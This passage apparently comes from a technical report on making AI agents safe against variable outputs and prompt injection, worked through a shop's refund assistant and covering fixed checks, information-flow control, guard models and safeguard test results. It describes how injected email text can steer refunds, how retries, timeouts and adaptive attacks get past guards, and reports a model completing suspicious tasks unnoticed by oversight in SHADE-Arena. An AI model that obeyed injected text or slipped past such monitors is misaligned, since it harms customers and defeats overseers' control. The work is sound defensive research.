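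| Guard model | Seed, batch size, hardware | Variable | Yes, through the text it judges | Verdict → payment code → refund |
| Payment code with retries | Network delay, lost replies | Variable | Yes, through the refund request | Sends the refund, possibly twice |
| Confirmation writer | Seed, batch size, hardware | Variable | Yes, through the customer's name and email | None; runs after the refund |

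The model alias looks fixed because its name in the configuration file doesn't change. Comparing two versions of the file will show no difference, and an hour-long test probably won't either. The team can sometimes replace the alias with a dated model version, but the fallback rule may still switch to another model.

A nightly rebuild can change which pages the search index returns for a query. An engineer who sends the same query 100 times in one afternoon will probably get the same pages each time and miss this. To detect it, the engineer has to repeat the query across several rebuilds and on every copy of the index that serves customers.

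The confirmation writer is the opposite case, a model whose output varies but has limited effect. It drafts a friendly message after each refund, and the wording changes every time. Ordinary code compares the draft with the payment record and sends a standard message instead if the draft contains a wrong amount, a link or anything else outside the rules. Customers may therefore see different greetings, but not a wrong amount.

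Nakatsu and Wang tested this arrangement. When the negotiation reached a deadlock, a model drafted a message to break it, and code checked the draft for required words before sending it. All five drafts failed the check, so the executive received the same prewritten message every time. A second model had reviewed the drafts and approved four. A map that sorted components by whether they contain a model would list the drafting step as a risk, although it had no effect on the message sent in these runs. Different drafts might have passed, so the step could still have changed the message, within the limits set by the check.

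#### What the rule finds

The rule marks three actions in the table as VARIABLE: the refund, free-text replies to customers, and notes written to memory. The replies are marked because nothing checks them, and the notes carry the mark into the next run. The confirmation message is LIMITED. The shop therefore lists the three VARIABLE actions as consequential, and watches the notes because one bad run can affect later payments through them.

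Because the model sits in the middle of the system, the rule marks almost everything after it. For a very simple assistant, the team may learn little more from the exercise than that it should check the refunds. The map becomes more useful when the team changes a label or adds a check and runs the rule again.

Suppose the shop moves to its own server with batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed, which makes the model fixed. The refund is still VARIABLE, because the search, the order record, the courier and the notes all feed the model, and the guard model and the payment code come after it. The move is expensive and changes nothing on the list of actions, though it may still be worthwhile for testing and investigating incidents.

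Now suppose the shop leaves the model unchanged and adds a fixed check, between the guard model and the payment code, that rejects any refund larger than the customer's payment. The rule still marks the refund VARIABLE rather than LIMITED, because the payment code runs after the check and has its own hidden inputs. If a reply is lost, a retry could pay the customer twice even though only one request passed through the check. Once the shop adds an idempotency key to prevent this, the team can relabel the payment step, and the refund's mark drops to LIMITED.

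A list of variable components would not have revealed this fault, because it depends on the order of the check and the retry. The map also shows which paths bypass a control. For example, if staff can trigger refunds from another program that calls the payment code directly, the map has an arrow from that program to the payment code that doesn't pass through the check.

### How published methods treat non-determinism

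*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduced a threat-modelling method called MAESTRO. It divides a system into seven layers: the foundation model, its data, the agent framework, infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the wider collection of agents and users. A team applies it in six steps: dividing the system into these layers, listing the threats in each, looking for threats that cross layers, assessing the risks, planning the defences, and putting them in place and monitoring them.

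Non-determinism hardly appears in that first version. Huang mentions it once by name, in a criticism of an older method called VAST, and lists agents' unpredictability among the gaps that MAESTRO should fill. The method has no step for identifying which parts vary. The Cloud Security Alliance's later article, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, gives non-determinism more prominence by naming it among the complexities that MAESTRO is meant to address.

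OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, followed with its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies OWASP's list of agent threats to systems of several agents. A playbook derived from that guide, MAESTRO's *Agentic Risk Factors*, lists non-determinism as one of four factors that make existing threats more dangerous. The others are autonomy, agent identity and communication between agents. A table describes how each factor appears in each layer.

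The playbook also describes how variation spreads. A changed model output leads to a different search, then a different tool call, and finally a different audit trail. This is close to carrying a label forward, and a team that already uses MAESTRO could add the marks when it looks for threats across layers. But the playbook assigns non-determinism by layer, and every layer has an entry, so the shop can't use it to learn that the input assembly is fixed while the search is variable, or that the retry comes after the check.

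A deterministic rule is the better way to enforce the shop's refund limit, because it applies the same maximum however much the requests vary. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* likewise tolerates variation in an agent's reasoning but not in enforcement. The playbook says that enforcing policy on non-deterministic agents requires probabilistic guardrails rather than deterministic rules. This advice is doubtful for refunds but makes more sense for questions that no simple rule can answer, such as whether a reply is rude.

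The playbook's worked examples may be more useful to the shop than its table. MAESTRO's *Case Studies* include an agent that handles expense claims using document retrieval, tools and human review, which resembles the refund assistant. The examples are plausible scenarios rather than real incidents, so the shop can use them to find threats to look for but not to estimate how often those threats occur.

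RAND organises its guidance by where systems fail: data and retrieval, tools and code execution, orchestration, access to the model, hosting, and the handling of outputs. It does not separate deterministic parts from non-deterministic ones, and several of its warnings apply to both. However, it covers weaknesses that mapping only the non-deterministic parts would miss. For example, the procedure would not mark a payment password shared between ten programs, because the password is deterministic.

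## Where to put fixed checks, and how they work

The support assistant can pay refunds, send free-text replies and write notes to memory, with no fixed check on any of these actions. Most of the model's output is harmless even when it varies. For example, it makes no difference whether the assistant searches the help pages for "late parcel" or "delayed delivery". If the shop checked the output of every model call, a rule strict enough to make such choices identical would reject good work, and a looser rule would catch nothing.

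Checking only at the end of a run would take less work, but by then the assistant may have already sent an email or made a payment.

A better rule is to check a varying result just before it gains authority or has an effect the shop can't reverse. A result gains authority when people or later steps treat it as settled, as they do with a note in a customer's record. By this rule, a search of the shop's own help pages needs no check. A query to the courier's tracking service needs one if it could contain customer data, because the shop can't take back what it has sent.

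In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave another reason to control effects when it warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. SQL injection hides database commands in data such as web form entries. Programmers stop it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The centre therefore advised developers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what a successful injection can do, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

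### The Deterministic Envelope

Mandl and colleagues turn the placement rule into a model they call the Deterministic Envelope. It divides a process into stages of this form:

accepted state → region of free variation → exit check → next accepted state

Within the region, a language model may take any path and produce any intermediate result. Before the run, the team decides which properties of the result matter (the function π introduced earlier) and which exit conditions C those properties must meet. It also records the prompt, model version, settings and permissions, none of which may change during the run. The exit check accepts a result y if and only if π(y) satisfies C. The next stage can't start from a rejected result, and if a later stage fails, the process can resume from the last accepted state.

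In their example, a coding agent has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers. The change has to meet seven conditions:

- It passes the acceptance tests for the new requirement.
- It passes all the existing tests.
- It adds no software library from outside an approved list.
- It leaves the service's public interface unchanged.
- It causes no new security warnings of medium or higher severity.
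- It changes files only in the payments folder.
- It leaves the acceptance tests themselves unchanged.

Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs from the same starting point. In the first, the agent writes the validation itself and meets every condition, so the process accepts the change. In the second, it uses a library that is not on the approved list, and the process rejects the change even though the code may work. In the third, the agent structures its code differently from the first run but meets the same conditions, so the process treats those two results as equivalent.

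The example doesn't specify whether the service should accept IBANs in lowercase letters, so one version that passes the exit check might allow them and another might not. The check limits only the properties that someone thought to include, so if this difference matters, the team has to add a condition for it.

Actions with effects outside the system limit how large the region of free variation can be. A database can hold an agent's changes until the exit check and discard them if the check fails, but the system can't recall an email once the agent has sent it. Each of these actions therefore needs its own check immediately beforehand, even in the middle of the agent's work.

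Mandl and colleagues recommend letting a language model act alone mainly where checking a result takes much less work than producing it. A refund qualifies because a few lines of code can compare it with the payment record. Refunds are hard to reverse, so this check has to run before the money is sent. A draft help page is hard to check automatically but easy to withdraw, so staff could review a sample later. A letter that admits legal liability is hard to check and hard to withdraw, so the advice is to require human approval or not use a model.

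The Deterministic Envelope is a conceptual model, and Mandl and colleagues report no experiment. Nobody has yet measured whether boundaries placed this way make real processes more stable, or how much work they add.

### From a proposal to a payment

Srinivasan, as summarised by Mandl and colleagues, describes the move from model output to real action as a contract with four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step and a reject step. At the shop, the model proposes a refund and ordinary code verifies it. The code then either commits the refund by paying it or rejects it.

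Suppose the shop adopts three rules. Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, each order gets at most one refund, and no refund exceeds £50 or the amount the customer paid. The process then works as follows:

1. The model writes a refund request. At this point it is only text and has no effect.
2. The code compares the request with a schema, a description of the permitted fields and their types. The schema allows an order number and an amount. The code rejects a request with a missing, extra or malformed field.
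3. The code looks up the order in the payment records, which the assistant cannot edit, and applies the rules to the values in the request.
4. If the request passes, the code pays it using the values it has just checked, without asking the model to write the request again.
5. If the request fails, the code logs it and either returns the reason to the model for a limited number of new tries or passes the case to a person.

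Steps 3 and 4 could look like this:

```
order = payment_records.find(request.order_number)
reject unless order exists
reject unless 0 < request.amount <= min(£50, order.amount_paid)

in one database transaction:
    reject if order.refunded
    order.refunded = true

pay(request.amount, to = order.card, key = order.number)
```

It is safer to prevent the model from setting an argument than to check the value afterwards. The request therefore has no field for a card. The code takes the card from the payment record, so no wording in an email can redirect the money to another card.

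The transaction makes other requests for the same order wait while the code reads and sets the "refunded" mark. Without the transaction, two simultaneous requests could both read the order as not yet refunded, and both would be paid. Because each order can have only one refund, its number can also serve as the idempotency key. The payment service would then recognise a repeat even if the model wrote a new request after a timeout. If a payment fails, the order stays marked as refunded and someone has to correct it, but this is a smaller problem than paying twice.

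A schema alone would not be enough, because a £5,000 refund has the right format and only the rule about amounts rejects it. Yagubyan found that agents mostly call the same tools in the same order but vary the values they pass, which is a good reason to check the values as well as the tool names.

Letting the model try again gives an injected instruction another chance to influence it. But every new request goes through the same fixed check, so a fraudster can't get a rejected £180 refund approved by submitting the same request a hundred times.

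The number of tries still needs a limit, or a failing agent may continue until it runs out of money or time. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a controller that enforces each rejection, stops after a fixed number of them, and names the check that failed. A pilot tested part of the design with a small model, on questions that take several searches to answer. The two versions without checks answered none of the ten questions and ran until they hit a limit. A version with checks but no separate planning step answered eight and declined the other two. Of the nine corrections in the pilot, eight came from fixed checks and one came from asking the same model to judge the work. The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, so it can't establish how often this would happen elsewhere.

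#### Where agent software lets a developer attach a check

A developer needs somewhere in the agent's software to attach such code. In September 2026, OWASP published a public preview of its Agent Control Standard for this purpose. According to Mandl and colleagues, the standard defines hooks, set points in a run where the agent's software queries a separate program called a Guardian. One hook comes before each tool call. The Guardian can allow, deny or modify the action, escalate it, or defer the decision.

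The standard provides a place for the shop's refund rules but doesn't specify which actions need them. Running a check at a hook also doesn't make it fixed, because the Guardian may use a language model to reach its verdict.

Current coding agents place their boundaries at different points. Mandl and colleagues compared the vendors' documentation in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code intercepts individual actions and has a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an action can reach. OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a policy on which actions need approval. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works more freely in its own copy of the project, but it can't approve or merge its own changes, so the main check comes at the end. That late check is reasonable because changes to a separate copy don't affect the original project until someone merges them. This reasoning doesn't cover the agent's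 network access, which GitHub restricts from the start.

### Whether constraints make repeated runs agree

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measured how such constraints affect variation between runs. Two open models each calculated expected losses on 12 loans and classified 10 contract clauses. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order.

The agents first worked without constraints. Dhage then set a fixed sequence of steps, allowed only one tool at each step, added validation of every tool's output, and limited retries. In the final version, the agent also had to write its plan in a fixed format, and code checked the plan before any tool ran. Each combination ran 100 times. The table shows the share of runs whose full record exactly matched the most common record.

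| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed steps and tools | Fixed-format plan added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contracts, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contracts, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first set of constraints appeared to make the agents less consistent on contracts. Dhage traced this to the free-text plans. The exact-match score counted two runs as different if one plan contained "load_document" and the other "Load Document". In successful runs, the tools, their order and the final output were almost always the same, even without constraints.

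The fixed format removed this difference partly by changing what the software logged. Once a plan passed the check, the software logged a standard version of it instead of the model's own words, so some of the rise to 100% comes from the change in logging rather than from the agent's behaviour. The paper's abstract gives 100% for all four combinations, but its results give 98% for one, because the model failed to call a required tool in two runs.

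The final constrained version took 14% to 25% less time than the unconstrained one with Qwen and 41% to 47% more with Gemma, although both models used fewer tokens. Dhage tested only tasks whose correct path was known in advance, and the tests included no attacks on the agents. A support assistant has to decide what to do after reading an email, so it can't follow one fixed path in every case.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

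The shop needs no rule for a tool the assistant doesn't have. If the assistant never needs to change a customer's address, removing the address-change tool prevents accidents and attacks that would use it.

One of AgentDojo's built-in defences asks a model, at the start of each task, which tools the task needs, and removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the defence's effect from AgentDojo's published results for 76 tasks with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack stayed about the same (67.1% before, 69.7% after). Because a model chooses the tools, the list may change between runs. A shop with a single purpose can write a fixed list instead. In both cases, an attack can still use the tools that remain.

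A permission also has to apply at a level where its meaning is clear. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of agents that control a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks would make little sense, since the same click can open a menu or buy a ticket. The ceLLMate system therefore applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, which describe the actual operation. For the same reason, the shop should check the refund request sent to the payment service, not the button an employee or agent pressed.

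#### Keeping outside text away from the main model

Isolation limits what an injected instruction can reach. In an ordinary agent, everything the tools return stays in the model's input for the rest of the run, so the model rereads an injected instruction at every later step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they first appeared in the first tool's result, 15.4% when they first appeared in the second, and 5.9% in the third. The paper attributes the difference to repeated reading, which in effect gives the attacker several attempts from one injection.

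In one system, the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result and returns only a few fields, in a format the main agent chose beforehand. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and adding two further defences reduced it to 0.78%. When not under attack, the system completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent.

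At the shop, a worker model could read the customer's email and return only an order number and one of five complaint types, so the main model would never see the injected line about an immediate full refund. That line could still cause the worker to return the wrong complaint type, because isolation limits the attacker's influence to the permitted fields but doesn't ensure that their values are correct.

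#### Tying an approval to one request

When a rule requires approval, the approval should apply only to the exact request that the code will send. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) makes each approval single-use and ties it to a hash, a short value calculated from the whole request that changes if any part of the request changes.

This closes the gap described earlier, in which a manager approves £18 and the model then writes the request again. With a hash, a new request for £180 would not match the approval, so the code would reject it. If the details are right, the code can send the stored request that the manager saw.

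### Tracking where data came from

The rules so far apply to the request itself. Information-flow control also covers where the request's values came from and what influenced the decision to act. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence and not from content alone. For example, a refund of £18 looks the same whether the shop's policy or a stranger's email caused it.

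#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the plan from the data. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the agent first writes a program to complete the user's task, and security software can analyse the program before it runs. A second model with no access to tools reads the outside text. An injected line may therefore change a value the program handles, but it can't add a tool call to the plan.

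Wen and colleagues, whose system competes with CaMeL, accept that designs like it give strong security. They object that these designs typically restrict which tools an agent can call as it works, which hinders the agent when the right next step depends on what it finds.

#### FIDES

Microsoft's system FIDES attaches labels to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for trust and another for the people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter labels:

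trust(x, y) = trusted only if both x and y are trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, ordinary code applies a policy to these labels. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read all of it.

In a simple version of this, the whole conversation becomes untrusted once the agent reads one email from outside, and the policy blocks many later actions. FIDES avoids some of this by storing untrusted data in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name but not its contents, and can pass the variable to a tool. It can also send a question about the contents to a second model that has no tools. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, the outside text can influence the plan by at most one bit, which a policy may accept.

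On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, an undefended agent fell for 152 injections. With the policies switched on, none succeeded, according to Costa and colleagues, who excluded cases that the benchmark had counted even though the policy had blocked or permitted the action in question. The policies reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Type of task | No policy | Policy with simple labels | Policy with FIDES |
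|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average over the four types is 84% without a policy, 42% with simple labels and 50% with FIDES. Travel is the exception for two reasons. The policy allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so the simple agent could work normally, and GPT-4o sometimes misused the variables in FIDES. A stronger model, o1, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES.

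The policy check is fixed, but the labels depend on which data the model reads. In one Slack task, the agent requested a list of channels it didn't need. This made the conversation untrusted, and the policy blocked the rest of the task. In a banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It checked the transactions by their amounts and never opened the untrusted descriptions, so the policy allowed the change. Another run of the same task could read different data and get a different verdict. This variation affects which tasks succeed, but it can't make the check allow an action its policy forbids.

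A fixed check can do more harm than good when another control already stops most attacks. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes its plan before reading outside data. Four of 949 attacks on it succeeded. Adding information-flow checks stopped those four but reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checks rejected plans that used untrusted tool results in sensitive calls.

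#### APPA

APPA is meant to reduce this drawback. It also uses labels, but when a rule blocks an action, the software looks for a permitted way to continue. The agent might complete a required step it skipped, get a one-time approval, or read the untrusted text in a separate branch that returns only fixed fields. In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, a support agent reads a public web page in such a branch and later gets a manager's approval for a large refund.

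APPA checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it works out what labels the conversation would have afterwards. Checking only the current labels would allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in one step, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet. After the call, APPA checks what the tool returned before the model sees it.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models and recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. Agents using APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of attacks on agents, and 88% to 90% on Bench-Corp, a set of office tasks the researchers made. Unrestricted agents completed 90% to 92.5% of Bench-Corp tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Most of APPA's usefulness came from the ways it lets agents continue after a block. With one model, completion fell to 35% when the researchers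 removed APPA's recovery suggestions, and to 56.5% when they removed its separate branches.

The 1,320 runs repeated only 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs, for which the rule of three would put the true attack rate below 0.23%. The corresponding author works for Archestra, which publishes an open-source version of APPA. The tests also included configurations of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations and note that the configurations lacked rules for several Bench-Corp requirements, so the figures do not measure FIDES in general.

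#### Using provenance at the shop

A strict trust policy would stop the support assistant from paying any refund, because every request starts with an email from outside. The shop could instead apply the policy to each field, so that the amount paid and the card must come from the payment record and the email may supply only the order number and the complaint type. The reader labels would stop the assistant from sending one customer's address to another in a reply, whatever the email contains.

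### How much the refund rules can lose

The £50 limit makes it possible to estimate the loss from wrong decisions. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 emails a day and wrongly grants a refund in 0.2% of cases. The expected loss is then at most

10,000 × 0.002 × £50 = £1,000 a day

The true figure would be lower if some of the wrong refunds were under £50. If the errors are independent, most days would have between 11 and 29 wrong refunds, so a bad day could cost about £1,450.

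The £50 in this calculation is much more certain than the 0.2%. A few tests can confirm that the code rejects a refund of £50.01. The shop needs about 1,500 test runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%, and the result would apply only to emails like those tested. If a fraudster found a wording that always worked and used it in every email, the same formula would give £500,000 a day.

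The shop can also limit this by capping the total the assistant may pay in a day. Suppose valid refunds usually come to £8,000 a day. With a cap of £12,000, the shop can't lose more than that in a day, even if the assistant approves every request. Once the assistant reaches the cap, further refunds wait for a person. A fraudster could use up the cap to delay other customers' refunds, but a delay is easier to put right than a fraudulent payment.

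The other two rules reduce what a fraudster gains from repeated attempts. If a fraudster sent an email with a 3% chance of success 100 times about the same order, it would work three times on average, but only the first success would pay out because each order can be refunded only once. Refunds go back to the card that paid, so someone who writes about another person's order gains nothing. A customer can still get back up to £50, once per order, for goods that were fine.

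### What a fixed check lets through

That customer's request breaks no rule. The order exists, the amount is correct, and the money goes to the right card, but the parcel arrived and the customer is lying. The check tests the form of a request and can't determine the intention behind it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested enforced limits on what agents may do, lists 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the legitimate task, so a rule about types of action can't separate the two.

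Rules can also be incomplete. Afoud and Wu point out that a deterministic check is repeatable but not necessarily correct, and that it will pass any error its rule does not express. For example, if the assistant can also issue store credit but the rules cover only refunds, one email could produce a £500 credit, a loss not included in the estimate of £1,000 a day. A request that exploits such a gap will work every time until someone changes the rule.

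Strict rules also block valid requests. Customers would have to wait for a member of staff if their faulty kettle cost £60, their card had expired or their order contained two broken items. Costa and colleagues found that many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were ones it was meant to block. In these tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Before setting the £50 limit, the shop could run the rules against last year's refunds and count how many honest customers they would have delayed.

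Free-text replies are harder to control this way. Code can check the recipient, links and amounts, much as it does for confirmation messages, but it can't reliably detect a promise the shop won't keep.

A check is useful only if the agent can't change it or go around it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so anyone who took over that code could also take over the controls. Some of these agents can also rewrite their own program. Safety rules in the agents' instruction files offer even less protection, because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

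In the payment-service example, Mandl and colleagues give the agent no write access to the acceptance tests, the list of approved libraries or the test settings. The shop should likewise run its refund code as a separate service and store the limits, payment records and "refunded" marks where the assistant can't write. Only that service should hold the password for the payment company. If the assistant had the password and could send web requests, an injected instruction could make it pay a refund directly, bypassing the £50 rule.

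## Controls that themselves vary: guard models and human approval

The shop's refund code can't check whether a reply makes a promise the shop won't keep, or whether a customer is lying about a parcel. The shop can have a guard model or an employee judge these questions. Either may give different verdicts on the same request, so the control can vary as the assistant does.

### A guard model inside the trusted computing base

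When a policy depends on a guard model's verdict, the guard becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the policy holds only as often as the guard is right:

P(wrong refund paid) = P(assistant requests it) × P(guard accepts it, given that the assistant requested it)

If the assistant requests a wrong refund for 0.2% of emails and the guard accepts 5% of those requests, the shop pays a wrong refund for one email in 10,000. The 5% has to be measured on wrong requests the assistant actually makes. An email that tricks the assistant may also trick a guard that reads it, so the guard's miss rate on a public set of attacks could be much too low for this calculation.

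*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security software that controls everything an agent reads, remembers and does. The design assumes that the agent and its model may both misbehave, so it leaves them outside the trusted computing base. But two of the layers that constrain the agent are themselves language models, one that filters incoming text and one that judges proposed actions. Zou and colleagues list this as a limitation because nobody has established how well these classifiers withstand attacks on agents, and one classifier's failure could spread to other parts of the system. They ask whether the model that judges actions could be removed if the deterministic checks around it were expressive enough.

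Their design also shows that a strictly enforced control can still vary between runs. Before a tool starts, the software works out which operating system calls the tool may make, and the operating system blocks all others. A language model helps decide which calls to allow, so the same request could produce a different list on another run. The agent's permissions and the tool's declared needs still limit what the list can include.

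### Two guards against the same attack

A second guard seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on which attacks it misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two guards each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 5% get past both and the second guard adds nothing. If the second guard misses half of what the first one missed, 2.5% get past both.

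Two guards are unlikely to fail independently if they use the same underlying model, had similar training data or read the same text. The shop can measure this by running the second guard only on attacks that the first one missed. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first guard would miss about 50. If the second guard failed independently, it would miss two or three of those 50. If it misses 25 instead, the shop should not multiply the two miss rates.

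Running the same guard twice helps only with attacks that it misses by chance. If a guard always misses 4% of attacks and misses each of the others about 1% of the time, one run misses about 5% of attacks and two runs still miss about 4%.

### Asking again after a rejection

Repetition can also weaken a guard. Suppose a guard wrongly accepts a bad request 2% of the time, and the orchestrating code asks again after each rejection. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the guard accepts within ten tries is

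1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

As when the code reruns the assistant after a timeout, the extra attempts come from the shop itself. Three rules prevent this.

First, the code should treat a rejection by the guard as final, because running the guard again makes the control more lenient. It may run the guard again after an acceptance, which makes the control stricter.

Second, the code should store each verdict with a hash of the exact request and everything the guard read. If the same request comes back, the code returns the stored verdict without running the guard. The assistant could still get a new verdict by changing £18.00 to £17.99, so the code also has to count rejections per order and pass the case to a person after, say, two. A bad request has about a 4% chance of getting through in two tries.

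Third, the code should refuse the action when the guard crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. Some developers let the action proceed in these cases to keep the service running. If the guard fails to answer 1% of the time, letting those actions proceed raises the 2% miss rate to about 3%. An attacker who can make the guard time out, perhaps with a very long email, would get past it every time.

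These rules send more valid refund requests to staff. If the guard wrongly rejects 3% of 400 valid requests a day, staff must review 12 extra cases daily.

### What safeguards have achieved in tests

Guards that sometimes fail can still stop most attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests of the model with and without added safeguards, including probes, which are small detectors that check the model's internal state for signs of an injected instruction. In the browser test, professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. The other two tests used Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results when the model reasoned at length before acting.

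| Type of work | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 62.8% to 3.9%.

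Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the safeguards missed an attack that would have fooled the model: about 2% in the browser, 30% in coding and 72% in computer use. A team that applied the browser figure to a different kind of agent could badly underestimate its risk. In computer use, Anthropic found no statistically significant change in the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. The apparent rise came from a single scenario, where no attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them.

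The browser result also depends on which model the attacks were developed against. The attackers developed them against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the others. With the safeguards on, 4.2% of attempts against Opus 4.7 succeeded, and the attacks broke 12.4% of environments.

A guard's version can matter as much as its presence. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An unannounced update to the guard, like one to the model behind an alias, can make a customer's test results out of date.

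VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that developers who call the model directly don't get the safeguards. If the shop built its assistant that way, it would have to add its own guards. Meta publishes two, a classifier and a model that audits the agent's behaviour. Together they cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

#### Two layers that should fail separately

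Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 reports tests of a stronger combination in the same kind of browser environment. Probes inspect inputs, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. The number of environments broken fell from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8, from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5, and from 11 to 0 for Opus 5. The models also reasoned at length in these runs.

The last result prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but it is the weakest evidence for the safeguards because only 11 environments contained an attack that worked on Opus 5 without them. The results for the other two models are stronger evidence, but by the rule of three, no failures in 129 environments is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar environments.

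Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. That difference is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but an instruction disguised as a normal part of the task might pass both. The card gives no miss rate for the classifier alone in this test, so readers can't check whether the failures are independent. The probes alone were less effective in coding. For Mythos 5, they reduced the success rate of attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11 out of 40.

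#### Attackers who know about the guard

Testing a new defence on existing attacks shows only how well it handles attackers who weren't expecting it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., late 2025) makes this point and reports that published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed against stronger attacks that adapted to them. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks.

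The browser figures are open to a serious objection because the Opus 4.8 card doesn't say whether the attackers had the safeguards switched on while developing their attacks. If the safeguards were off, the 0.5% shows how well the probes catch attacks built to fool a model. Attacks built to fool the probes as well might succeed more often.

An agent may also get past a monitor without an outsider's help. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed suspicious tasks without triggering automated oversight 18% of the time in SHADE-Arena, a test built to measure this.

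### Layered probabilities or fixed rules

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of control, however well built, can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Before it moves, one layer can check its plan against the instructions and the home's policies. A second layer can check the surroundings only once the robot observes them, and may find that a room is closed for a clinical procedure. A third layer watches for collisions while the robot is moving.

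Each layer meets its guarantee with some probability. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where engineers can achieve them, but think that they make no sense for a whole system that contains a language model and acts in an uncertain world. The system is safe only if all three layers succeed, so

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each work 95% of the time and each covers a separate danger, one failure is enough to cause harm, and the system is safe at least 85% of the time. The figure is 85.7% if the failures are independent and 95% if all three layers always fail together. Shared failures therefore make this design safer, although they hurt when two guards check for the same attack. An engineer has to know which arrangement a system has before combining the numbers.

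The paper also gives a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, this bound is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. In the example where they always fail together, it adds three times 5% to the 85% and gives 100%, but the true figure is 95%. The error matters most when one language model runs several layers, which the paper warns may then all fail at once.

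Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can derive these probabilities from theory for agents based on language models. Engineers have to estimate them from runs whose steps are not independent, and repeat the estimates whenever the model changes.

A fixed rule such as the £50 limit avoids most of this work. Using only fixed rules also keeps the trusted computing base small and avoids false rejections that vary from day to day. But fixed rules can't assess the tone of a reply or detect that a complaint resembles one the shop received yesterday.

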